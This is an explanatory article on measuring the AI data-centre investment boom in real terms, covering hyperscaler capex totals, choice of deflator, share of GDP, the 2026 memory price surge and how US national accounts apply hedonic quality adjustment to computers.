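# Measuring the AI investment boom in real rather than nominal terms

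## Nominal and real measures of AI spending

The AI investment boom is the rise in spending on data centres, and on the servers, chips and network equipment inside them, since the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Companies report this spending as capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on assets that last for years. In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, the economics writer Klein (2026) found that six listed companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX) were spending at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, seven times the level at the end of 2022. TrendForce, a market-research firm, forecast in October 2026 that nine cloud companies would spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) lists the nine as Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft,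 Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

Both figures are in current dollars. A dollar bought less in 2026 than in 2022, and the prices of servers and memory chips moved differently from prices in general. Neither total therefore shows how much more equipment the companies installed, or how much the rest of the economy gave up. Adjusting for price changes can make the measured boom smaller or larger, depending on which prices one uses.

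### Which companies, and at what date

A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centres, and analysts disagree about which companies to count. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted only Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. These four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and their guidance for the full year was $720–740 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gave a total of up to $828 billion for five large technology companies.

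These figures are more consistent than they seem. Klein's $1 trillion is an annual rate, which is one quarter's spending multiplied by four, so it represents about $250 billion in the quarter. Subtracting the spending of Fitzgerald's four companies leaves roughly $40 billion for Oracle and SpaceX. Spending also rose 22% in a single quarter by Fitzgerald's count, so an annual rate based on the third quarter is well above what the same companies will spend over the calendar year.

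The date of a forecast matters as much as the companies it covers. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) covered eight companies. By the following May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) had added ByteDance and raised the forecast to $830 billion. In August the forecast was $886.7 billion, nearly 90% of it from the five North American companies, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). The forecast for the same nine companies rose by 15% from May to October.

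The research group Epoch AI found that companies define capex differently when they talk to investors. Microsoft includes new finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases) and equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta includes the principal it repays on such leases. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Oracle report only cash payments. To get a consistent series, Epoch AI used regulatory filings to add up each company's cash payments and new finance leases. On that basis, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* gives $411 billion for the same companies and year, using a dataset compiled by the investing platform BestBrokers.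 Finance leases probably explain most of the difference.

| Source | Companies | Period | Nominal total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | $1 trillion |
| TrendForce, in EconoTimes | Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | 2026, forecast of 14 October | $957 billion |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | Five large technology companies | 2026, as of 31 October | Up to $828 billion |
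| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta | 2026, company guidance as of 30 October | $720–740 billion |
| Epoch AI | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 2025, with finance leases | Nearly $500 billion |
| Compare the Cloud | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 2025 | $411 billion |

Klein's six companies exclude OpenAI and Anthropic because neither is yet a listed company with comparable audited accounts. The omission is smaller than it looks because both mostly rent computing power from the listed companies, whose capex already includes the machines. It will grow as the two begin to buy their own equipment. The totals also include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets, which analysts can't separate out using the filings.

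### Nominal, real and the choice of deflator

A nominal figure counts the dollars of the day. A real figure takes out the change in prices, by division:

real spending = nominal spending ÷ price index

The price index in this formula is the deflator. It equals 1 in the base period the analyst chooses, though statistical agencies usually publish it with the base set at 100. The consumer price index, which tracks the prices American households pay for food, rent, fuel and other everyday purchases, has its base in 1982–84. It stood at 337.511 in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), so a basket of goods that cost $100 in the base period cost about $337.51 by then. Because the base is arbitrary, price changes are measured by the ratio of the index between two dates, not the difference in points. For example, a rise from 112.5 to 121.5 and a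 rise from 225 to 243 are both increases of 8%.

Suppose a company buys 100 servers at $100,000 each, spending $10 million. A year later the same model costs $125,000, and the company again buys 100, spending $12.5 million. Its nominal spending has risen by 25%, but the index of server prices has also risen, from 1 to 1.25. Dividing $12.5 million by 1.25 gives real spending of $10 million, the same as the year before, because the company bought the same number of servers.

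Suppose also that prices across the economy rose by 4% over the same year, and that the nominal value of everything the country produced rose by 6%. Dividing the company's $12.5 million by 1.04 gives about $12 million, a real increase of 20%. As a share of national output, its spending has gone up by 18%. The same purchase has grown by nothing, by 20% or by 18%, and all of these figures are correct, because they answer different questions:

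- **What did society give up?** A general deflator, such as the consumer price index, covers prices across the economy. It converts the spending into the other goods and services that the same money would have bought.
- **How much equipment did the buyers obtain?** An own-price deflator follows the prices of the goods actually bought, here servers.
- **How large was the effort for the economy?** Spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a period, sets the outlay against the resources available.

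The general deflator and the share of GDP are useful for judging whether data centres are drawing money away from housing or factories. They are of little use for estimating how much computing power will exist next year, which requires the own-price deflator. Much confusion comes from using a measure suited to one question to answer another, as when a commentator takes a doubling of capex to mean a doubling of machines.

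The own-price deflator is also the hardest to build, because the servers on sale change from year to year. If the $125,000 server computes twice as fast as the old one, a statistician may reasonably treat it as two old servers at $62,500 each. The price has then fallen by 37.5%, the index is 0.625, and the company's real purchases have doubled from $10 million to $20 million. Treating an improvement in quality as a fall in price is called quality adjustment. It can raise measured real growth from zero to 100% for the same invoices. The official US price index for computers relies heavily on it.

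Actual server sales show the same split between price and quantity, though less clearly. Worldwide server revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 52% higher than a year earlier, but the number of servers sold had risen by only 15.4%, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by EconoTimes. Revenue per server was therefore up by about 32%. Some of that increase came from buyers moving from ordinary servers to AI servers, which cost far more and do far more, rather than from inflation. Dell, by contrast, said its AI server revenue doubled over the year to July 2026 mainly because it sold more units, and less because of higher prices. Still, buyers report paying more for components. In May 2026, TrendForce attributed roughly $25 billion of Microsoft's spending outlook, then $190 billion, to higher component prices.

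A change in exchange rates affects an American company that earns dollars and buys equipment priced in dollars only if its foreign suppliers change those prices. It immediately affects a Japanese cloud company that pays in yen or a German shareholder who measures wealth in euros.

### Taking out general inflation

The simplest correction uses a general deflator, and the US GDP price index is a natural choice because it covers everything the American economy produces. With 2017 as 100, the index averaged 118.012 in 2022, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis had it at 134.057. The ratio is

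134.057 ÷ 118.012 = 1.136

so prices had risen by 13.6%. Applied to Klein's six companies, the correction is

7 ÷ 1.136 = 6.2

After adjusting for inflation, a sevenfold nominal increase becomes a little over sixfold. In 2022 dollars, the annual rate of $1 trillion is about $880 billion, compared with a starting point of about $143 billion. This adjustment slightly overstates the effect of inflation because Klein's starting point is the end of 2022, when prices were already above their average for the year.

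The consumer price index gives much the same result. Consumer prices rose by 22.0% over the five years to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026). That period begins more than a year before ChatGPT appeared and includes the high inflation of 2022, so the figure is an upper limit on inflation during the boom. Adjusting for the full 22% would still leave the sevenfold rise at 5.7 times in real terms.

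Annual figures allow the same exercise without relying on a single quarter. The table below covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The 2022 and 2025 figures come from Compare the Cloud, with Oracle subtracted, and the 2026 figure is the midpoint of the guidance that Fitzgerald collected. The 2026 price index is the average of the first three quarters.

| Year | Nominal capex | GDP price index (2022 = 100) | Real capex, in 2022 dollars |
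|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $151 billion | 100.0 | $151 billion |
| 2025 | $376 billion | 109.3 | $344 billion |
| 2026 (guidance) | $730 billion | 112.7 | $648 billion |

Nominal capex grows by a factor of 4.8 over the four years and real capex by a factor of 4.3. The last row probably uses a wider definition of capex than the other two, because the guidance includes some finance leases, so both multiples are somewhat too high. The ratio between them is unaffected because it depends only on the price index.

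The correction for general inflation is small compared with the other uncertainties in these numbers. Epoch AI fitted a growth curve to the five companies' quarterly capex from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025 and got 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. The GDP price index rose by about 2.7% a year over that period. Adjusting for this inflation lowers the growth rate to about 68%, which is still inside the interval. Including or excluding finance leases changes the 2025 total by about a fifth, more than twice the effect of three years of inflation. TrendForce's forecast for 2026 changed more between May and October than the general price level had since 2022.

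Inflation takes a few percentage points a year from any growth rate, which matters much less for something that nearly doubles than for something that grows slowly. US GDP in the third quarter of 2026 grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in current dollars and 4.3% in real terms, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), so rising prices accounted for nearly a third of the nominal growth. Over the year to the same quarter, the capex of Fitzgerald's four companies grew by 84% in nominal terms and by 78% after the same kind of correction for inflation. The boom is therefore not largely an effect of the dollar losing value, at least when that value is measured by the dollar's power to buy goods in general.

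### US inflation in late 2026

It fails even though inflation picked up during 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that consumer prices were 2.4% higher in February than a year earlier, and 4.2% higher in May. The annual rate then eased to 3.7% in September, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026).

There is no twelve-month rate for October because a lapse in government funding stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting survey data in October 2025, so the new figure has no year-earlier figure to compare with. The monthly increase was 0.4%, after 0.6% in September. Energy caused much of the year's unevenness. Energy prices rose by 3.9% in May, fell by 5.7% in June and rose by 5.2% in September. Petrol cost 37.4% more in October than a year earlier.

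Another official measure, the price index for personal consumption expenditures, covers a broader range of household spending and is watched closely by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It rose by 3.8% over the year to October, or by 3.3% without food and energy, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). Two days before that release, Reuters (2026) reported that traders saw about a 96% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point at its December meeting. Higher rates would raise the cost of borrowing to build data centres, which could slow the boom more than inflation has reduced its real size.

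### The share of the economy

Dividing spending by GDP avoids the need to choose a general deflator, because both are measured in the same quarter's dollars and general inflation cancels out. Klein added up American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and the construction of data-centre shells (the buildings without the machines). The total was 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a stable average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024.

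The doubling in Klein's share and the sevenfold rise in the six companies' capex measure different things. Klein's share covers every business in the country, including the office computers and telephone networks that firms were buying long before ChatGPT, and the hyperscalers' surge comes on top of that base. The excess over the old average, 1.2% of GDP, is a rough estimate of what the boom has added, assuming ordinary purchases would have kept their usual share. The six companies' capex also includes data centres outside the United States, which the American investment figures do not count.

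The 2.5% figure also excludes software, which Klein found still growing at its pre-ChatGPT pace, as well as the power stations that supply data centres and the factories that make the chips. A broader measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis combines information-processing equipment with software. It rose from 3.9% of GDP in mid-to-late 2023 to 4.7% by the end of 2024, and has now passed its dot-com peak, reached at the end of 2000. Comparisons with earlier booms depend a good deal on which measure one uses. Klein's narrower measure is the better guide to the size of the present boom, because software spending is large and has so far kept to its old trend.

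Neither ratio measures how much AI investment adds to GDP. Much of the equipment is imported, and national accountants subtract imports when they calculate GDP. A server built in Taiwan and installed in Virginia raises both investment and imports, so most of its price cancels out.

Spending as a share of GDP also doesn't measure how many machines companies buy. If every server doubled in price and companies kept buying the same number, the share would double. Price increases may be raising the share in 2026, because memory chip prices have been rising fast. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory chips alone make up 47% of the large cloud companies' capex.

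## The 2026 rise in memory prices

Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the working memory of computers, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at just under $200 billion. The capacity that manufacturers shipped, which the industry counts in bits, was up by only about 4%. Both figures come from the research firm Counterpoint, by way of TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. If they cover the same year, the average price of a bit rose to

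4.69 ÷ 1.04 = 4.5

times its earlier level. Consumer prices rose by 3.7% over the year to September, so a general deflator misses nearly all of this increase. An own-price deflator for AI equipment would catch it, but only if it gave memory the right weight, and analysts disagree widely about how much of the cloud companies' money goes on memory.

### What memory does in an AI server

A processor can calculate only as fast as memory supplies it with data. This matters for AI because a large model consists of billions of numbers that the chip has to read repeatedly as it produces an answer. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). USC's *DRAM Deficit* describes HBM as several layers of DRAM stacked vertically, with microscopic connections running through them, placed next to the processor on a shared silicon base. The short distance and many connections let the processor read data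 much faster than from an ordinary memory module.

AI servers also need memory outside the AI chips. The general-purpose processors that send data to those chips use modules of DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM, or LPDDR5X, a low-power type also found in phones. Training data and finished models are stored on enterprise solid-state drives (SSDs), which use NAND flash, a type of memory that keeps data when the power is off. Demand for the ordinary types of memory has grown with the spread of AI agents, which run programs and use software tools. General-purpose processors do much of that work. Counterpoint found that HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter even though HBM revenue nearly doubled.

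### Why supply did not follow demand

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron control nearly 92% of the DRAM market. According to the consultancy Deloitte, a memory factory often takes three to five years to build and bring up to full production. Deloitte estimates that the three largest memory makers may raise their combined capex by nearly 340% between 2024 and 2027, but it doesn't expect the new supply until 2029 or 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026) reports that Micron's HBM plant in Hiroshima and SK Hynix's expansions in South Korea could deliver meaningful output sooner, in 2027 or 2028.

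Manufacturers can also get more memory from existing factories by moving to a newer process that fits more bits on each wafer, but this also takes time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, notes that a smaller share of the chips usually works at first, and that installing new equipment can reduce the number of wafers a factory handles. TrendForce expects process changes and new factories to raise the combined supply of server DRAM and HBM by 27% in 2027, with the new factories contributing mainly in the second half.

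With total output almost fixed, data centres could get more memory only if other buyers got less. TrendForce estimates that HBM and server modules will take 51% of all DRAM bits in 2026, while shipments of phones and PCs have fallen by about 20%. The cloud companies have probably increased their purchases by much more than 4%, outbidding the makers of consumer devices. Counterpoint's split between price and quantity describes the whole DRAM market, so applying it to the cloud companies' own spending would overstate the role of price.

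### Contract prices through 2026

Large customers mostly buy memory at contract prices, which they negotiate with manufacturers in advance. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reproduces TrendForce's estimates of quarterly changes in these prices. When TrendForce released the figures in August, those for the third quarter were estimates and those for the fourth were forecasts. The last column below shows the cumulative increase in server DDR5 prices, calculated by compounding the midpoints of the ranges.

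| Quarter of 2026 | Server DDR5 | LPDDR5X | HBM4 | Server DDR5 price, fourth quarter of 2025 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +93–98% | +58–85% | – | 1.96 |
| Second | +53–58% | +80–85% | 0% | 3.04 |
| Third | +13–18% | +8–13% | 0% | 3.51 |
| Fourth | +3–8% | +0–5% | 0% | 3.70 |

The calculation for the year is

1.955 × 1.555 × 1.155 × 1.055 = 3.70

which is a rise of 270%, the same as TrendForce's own forecast for server DRAM in 2026. Adding up the four percentages would give only 172%, because each increase applies to a price that has already gone up. The bottom of each range multiplies to 3.4 and the top to 4.0.

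Prices began rising before 2026. TrendForce found that server DRAM prices rose by 64% in the second half of 2025, so over eighteen months they rose about sixfold (1.64 × 3.70 = 6.1). Enterprise SSD prices rose by about 35% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expected a further 235% rise in 2026, which would bring them to about 4.5 times their mid-2025 level. The August forecasts for the end of 2026 may prove too low, since by November TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM, a wider category than server DDR5, to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter.

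A figure of 270% compares the end of one year with the end of another, but companies buy servers all year round. Those that arrived in February 2026 cost less than they would have in December. The deflator for a year's capex should therefore compare average prices. The four levels in the table average 3.05, which is the average price in 2026 relative to the last quarter of 2025. The average for 2025 was itself below that quarter's price. If prices were flat in the first half of 2025 and the 64% rise was spread evenly over the second half, the average for 2025 was 0.75, and

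3.05 ÷ 0.75 = 4.1

The average price of server DRAM was thus about four times as high in 2026 as in 2025, an increase of about 300%, compared with 270% between the two year-ends. The ratio is 3.8 if all of the late-2025 rise is assigned to the third quarter and 4.3 if it is all assigned to the fourth. Each company's figure also depends on when it signed its contracts and how its deliveries were spread across the year.

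By the same arithmetic, if server DRAM stayed at its fourth-quarter 2026 price throughout 2027, its average price for 2027 would still be 21% higher than for 2026 (3.70 ÷ 3.05 = 1.21).

### RBC's split between price and volume

In February 2026 analysts at the investment bank RBC Capital Markets tried to separate the effect of memory prices from the growth in purchases. According to Business Insider's *Big Tech capex growth may be far slower than it looks*, they forecast that the largest hyperscalers would spend about $237 billion on memory for data centres in 2026, up from $107 billion in 2025. This $130 billion increase would account for about 45% of the growth in the companies' total capex. RBC attributed roughly $98 billion of the increase to higher prices alone.

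If $130 billion was 45% of the growth, total capex was due to rise by about $289 billion. Higher memory prices accounted for

98 ÷ 289 = 34%

of that, so removing them leaves about two-thirds of the nominal growth rate. At the time, analysts expected Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to spend almost $600 billion in 2026. The four had spent $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). That is nominal growth of 46%, and two-thirds of it is about 31%. The result is approximate because RBC's group was probably larger than these four companies, whose capex was due to rise by only about $190 billion.

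Business Insider reported that RBC expected a "notable deceleration" once memory prices were set aside. These figures imply one, since 31% is less than half the 72% a year at which capex grew up to the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's growth curve for five hyperscalers.

The $98 billion figure depends on how one divides the increase in memory spending between price and quantity. If memory prices rose by 92%, the memory bought in 2025 would have cost $98 billion more in 2026. RBC probably did something close to this calculation, because the price forecasts it used had DRAM more than doubling and NAND rising by over 85%. The remaining $32 billion would have bought about 16% more memory at 2026 prices. The same extra memory would have cost only $17 billion at 2025 prices. A strict real measure also removes this $15 billion difference, which raises the total price effect to $113 billion and lowers the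 four companies' growth from 31% to 28%.

A more serious weakness is that RBC's estimate is out of date. In August, TrendForce forecast price increases of 270% for server DRAM and 235% for enterprise SSDs, far above the increases RBC assumed. Capex plans for the same four companies also rose, to $720–740 billion by the end of October. Some of the increase went on the same equipment at higher prices.

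### What the companies reported

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, estimated on the earnings call of 29 April 2026 that higher component prices made up $25 billion of the company's $190 billion capex forecast. Without the higher prices, the forecast would have been $165 billion, so they added about 15%. Hood also expected them to add about $5 billion to capex in the June quarter. Total capex that quarter came to $41 billion.

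Microsoft's forecast then fell, even though component prices were rising. On its July call, Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast to about $175 billion but left its investment plans otherwise unchanged. It had extended the estimated life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, so more of its leases would count as operating leases, which its capex excludes. By October the forecast was about $170 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers had pushed some spending into 2027. Capex in the September quarter was $45.2 billion, compared with a company forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*).

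Most of the $20 billion drop in the nominal forecast came from a change in accounting, and none of it came from cheaper equipment. Microsoft still cited higher memory and storage costs in October, so the lower total was not a sign that memory prices were easing.

Meta raised its 2026 spending forecast by $10 billion in April. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed most of the increase to component costs, "particularly memory pricing", according to the news site index.vn. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in the same week that memory costs had "skyrocketed", but Amazon kept its forecast at $200 billion. It raised the forecast to $220 billion in July and kept it there in October (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). The new forecast is 72% more than the $128 billion Amazon spent in 2025. It also covers robots and satellites, so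 one can't attribute the $20 billion increase to memory, or even to data centres, without more detail.

Microsoft's $25 billion is smaller than contract prices would suggest. If memory cost four times as much as in 2025 and made up 30% of the company's $190 billion, the price effect would be about $43 billion. At 47%, it would be $67 billion. Part of the gap may come from the baseline. Hood did not say which earlier prices the company used for comparison, and if Microsoft's budget already allowed for some increase, the $25 billion is only the excess.

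The rest probably comes from the prices Microsoft actually pays. TrendForce has the contract price of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, flat from the second quarter of 2026 onwards, unlike the prices of other types of memory. A company that spends heavily on AI chips therefore faces a smaller average increase than one that buys only DDR5. If half of a company's memory bill at 2025 prices was for HBM, and the price of HBM stayed the same while the price of the rest quadrupled, the average price would be 2.5 times its 2025 level. If Microsoft's average memory price doubled and its memory share was 30%, the price effect would be $28 billion, close to the figure Hood gave.

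Long-term agreements also give large buyers some protection. TrendForce found that some agreements signed since the second quarter of 2026 include price ceilings, but these do not reverse earlier increases, and most of the year's rise in server DDR5 prices had happened by the end of June. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia buys DRAM at prices well below those the hyperscalers pay, which holds down the cost of its servers. AMD doesn't get the same prices, and its AI chips generally carry more memory.

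### Memory's share of capital expenditure

The size of the correction depends on how much of the companies' spending goes to memory. In April 2026 SemiAnalysis estimated that memory would make up roughly 30% of hyperscaler capex that year, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024. Deloitte uses the same estimate and gives 36% for 2027. TrendForce's figures are much higher, at 47% for 2026 and 68% for 2027. They cover a somewhat different group of companies and came out four months later, after prices had risen further, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap.

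Memory makers' revenue is one check on the 47% and 30% shares. When TrendForce published the 47% figure, it expected nine cloud companies to spend $886.7 billion in 2026, which implies $417 billion on memory. The 30% share would imply $266 billion. Counterpoint puts DRAM revenue at $97 billion in the first quarter and almost $200 billion in the third. If revenue grew at the same rate in the second and third quarters, and the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for the year is about $635 billion. HBM and server modules account for 51% of the bits, which would be worth about $325 billion at the average price.

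To spend $417 billion, the nine companies would have to buy all of that, plus more than $90 billion of flash. Other businesses buy servers too, so TrendForce's share is possible only if server memory sells for well above the average price or flash purchases are very large. The higher price is somewhat plausible, since Counterpoint expected HBM4 to approach $4 per gigabit, compared with an average of $1.90 for all DRAM. The lower estimate requires neither assumption.

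Forecasts of total memory sales don't settle which estimate is right. TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) predicted sales of $706 billion for 2026, a rise of 248%. TrendForce's implied $417 billion is 59% of that total, and the lower estimate is 38%. But by the third quarter DRAM revenue alone had reached an annual rate of almost $800 billion, so the April forecast now looks too low. A larger total makes the higher share easier to believe.

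Nvidia's revenue offers another check, because money that cloud companies spend on memory can't also go to Nvidia. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, found that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026. Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers was $48.7 billion, or 26.8% of that spending. The share had peaked at 33.2% three quarters earlier, around the time memory prices began to climb. Higher memory prices may explain some of the decline, though a shift towards chips that the cloud companies design themselves would have the same effect.

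Adding Nvidia's 26.8 cents to TrendForce's 47 gives nearly 74 cents, but this sum counts some memory twice. Nvidia buys HBM, attaches it to its chips and charges the customer for the whole product, so the HBM appears in both figures. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts HBM at 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. That is a share of what the chip designer pays for parts, and the selling price is much higher. If components came to a quarter of Nvidia's selling price, HBM would be about 16% of the price:

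0.63 × 0.25 × 26.8 cents = 4.2 cents

With TrendForce's share for memory, memory and Nvidia together would take about 70 cents of each dollar once the overlap is removed. In Microsoft's accounts, short-lived assets, mainly processors and the equipment around them, made up about two-thirds of capex in the first half of 2026 and three-quarters in the September quarter. The rest went on buildings and other long-lived assets. TrendForce's share would therefore leave at most about five cents for general-purpose processors, network equipment from other suppliers, AMD's chips and the cloud companies' own designs. If memory's share were 30%, memory and Nvidia would take about 53 cents, leaving 14 to 22 cents for these other items. Microsoft may not be typical, but Google and Amazon rely more on chips of their own design, so TrendForce's share is harder to reconcile with their spending.

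Data on individual machines also suggest a lower share. Memory makes up roughly a quarter of the cost of parts in some high-end AI server racks, according to Deloitte, and servers account for about 60% of the cost of building a typical AI data centre, which puts memory at about 15% of the total. That estimate is too low for the companies as a whole, because it leaves out storage and the ordinary servers they also buy, and because prices kept rising after analysts collected the data in the spring. But these factors alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 15% and 47%.

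TrendForce's forecast for 2027 has an awkward implication of its own. It expects total capex to grow by 50% while memory's share goes from 47% to 68%. Everything other than memory would then shrink from 53% of the 2026 total to

0.32 × 1.5 = 48%

of it, a fall of 9%. The cloud companies would be spending less than in 2026 on processors, buildings, power equipment and networks combined, in the middle of the largest expansion in their history. Meanwhile their spending on memory would more than double. TrendForce itself suggests that companies might respond by raising their budgets again, or by putting less memory in each system, which would alter how much computing power the money provides. Either response would bring the share below 68%.

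Based on these checks, the share for 2026 is probably closer to 30% than to 47%. It is likely somewhat above 30%, because when SemiAnalysis made its estimate, it expected DRAM prices only to "more than double" during the year.

### Growth without the memory price effect

Memory's share of capex and the average increase in memory prices together determine how much of the growth in capex is real. In August, TrendForce forecast that the cloud companies' capex would grow by 98% in 2026, so $100 of spending in 2025 becomes $198. If 30% of the $198 is for memory, that is about $59. If memory costs three times as much as in 2025, the same chips would have cost about $20 at the old prices, and the total would be $158. Growth is then 58% instead of 98%. The table repeats the calculation for other values, with all other prices unchanged.

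| Average memory price in 2026, relative to 2025 | Growth if memory is 30% of capex | Growth if memory is 47% of capex |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 68% | 51% |
| 3 times | 58% | 36% |
| 4 times | 53% | 28% |

The bottom row assumes that all memory rose as much as server DDR5, which overstates the increase for companies that also buy a lot of HBM. The upper two rows are more realistic and, with a memory share nearer to 30%, imply that purchases grew by roughly 50–65% in real terms and that higher memory prices caused between a third and a half of the nominal growth. Memory prices take 30 percentage points or more off nominal growth, compared with the roughly six points that general inflation took off the growth of the four largest companies' capex over the year to the third quarter.

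Even after this correction, the companies bought much more equipment in 2026 than in 2025. The correction also treats servers with the same amount of memory as the same product from year to year, so it does not account for faster processors.

### Prices in 2027 and after

HBM is likely to be the main source of further increases. TrendForce expects its contract prices to rise by 70–140% in 2027. With HBM at 63% of component costs, that alone would raise an AI chip's component costs by 44–88%. If components again make up a quarter of the selling price, and the designer passes on only the added dollar cost, chip prices would rise by 11–22%. TrendForce notes that higher memory prices give Nvidia a stronger justification for raising its own, so the increase could be larger. SemiAnalysis already expected the price of Nvidia's B200 chip to rise by up to 20% by the end of 2026, largely because of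 memory. These estimates don't include any US tariff on memory chips.

For other types of memory the evidence is mixed. One benchmark price for NAND flash was flat in October after 21 months of increases, and the chairman of the memory-module company Transcend sees little room for further rises in either DRAM or NAND. But TrendForce said in November that DRAM prices would rise faster in the first quarter of 2027, and Micron reported that customers had already committed to most of its supply for the following year (Swain 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*).

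Past shortages ended in a glut. High prices lead manufacturers to invest, and by the time demand weakens they have already spent billions of dollars on factories and equipment. SemiAnalysis points out that manufacturers also keep moving to newer processes during a downturn, so supply keeps growing and prices fall further. Deloitte says a surge usually lasts 12 to 18 months but expects this one to last longer, possibly until 2029 or 2030, because advanced factories take more time and money to build.

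If memory prices fall, the correction will work in the opposite direction. Suppose memory is 40% of a company's capex and its price halves. The same equipment then costs 20% less, and a company that reports a 10% cut in nominal capex is buying about 12% more equipment.

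## How the US national accounts deflate computers

Correcting for memory prices leaves out improvements in processors. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, tries to allow for both price and performance by dividing business spending on computers by a quality-adjusted price index. Over the year to the first quarter of 2026, this spending grew by about 73% in nominal terms and 65% in real terms. The eight-point gap is far smaller than the 30 points or more that memory prices seem to take off the cloud companies' growth in 2026.

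### Where the prices come from

BEA gets most of its prices from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which asks a sample of companies each month what they charge for closely specified products. The BLS producer price index covers goods made in the United States, and its import price index covers goods from abroad. BEA splits investment into detailed products, divides the spending on each by a domestic index, an import index or a mixture of the two, and combines the results.

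Choosing a source index takes judgement. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced a switch for consumer software from a single consumer price index to a composite of three indexes, for packaged software, game publishing and hosting. For legal services, BEA dropped a consumer price index whose unpublished values had become erratic. The preview listed no change for business computers.

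Revisions to source prices can change real GDP even when spending stays the same. In November 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) raised its estimate of real growth in the third quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, but its estimate of nominal growth rose only from 5.6% to 6.2%. About a third of the revision to real growth therefore came from lower measured prices. Software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised the producer prices that BEA uses to deflate it, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). GDP growth revisions at least this large are fairly common, and Wolfers (2026), in *The Whole GDP Conspiracy Falls Apart on One Word. Maybe Two*, counted 32 in the previous 239 quarters.

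### Quality adjustment and the hedonic method

The simplest way to measure price changes is to follow the same model from month to month, which statisticians call the matched-model method. It works well when sellers cut the price of an old model as a better one arrives. If they keep the old model's price unchanged and then stop making it, the method records no price change, even though buyers now get more for their money.

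The hedonic method instead estimates what buyers pay for each feature of a machine. A statistician collects the prices and specifications of many models and fits an equation such as

ln(price) = a + b × ln(speed) + c × ln(memory) + d

Here b and c measure how strongly price rises with speed and memory. The term d takes a different value in each period and captures the price change that the features don't explain.

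In the earlier example, a $125,000 server is twice as fast as the $100,000 one it replaces. If both have the same memory and b is 0.6, doubling the speed raises the expected price by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52. The new server would therefore have cost about $152,000 at the old period's prices, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 18% (125 ÷ 152 = 0.82). Counting the new server as two old ones gave a fall of 37.5%. If the old server still sells for $100,000, the matched-model method gives no fall. For a company that buys 100 old servers in one period and 100 new ones in the next, real growth is 52% using the formula, 100% counting each new server as two old ones, and 25% using the matched-model method.

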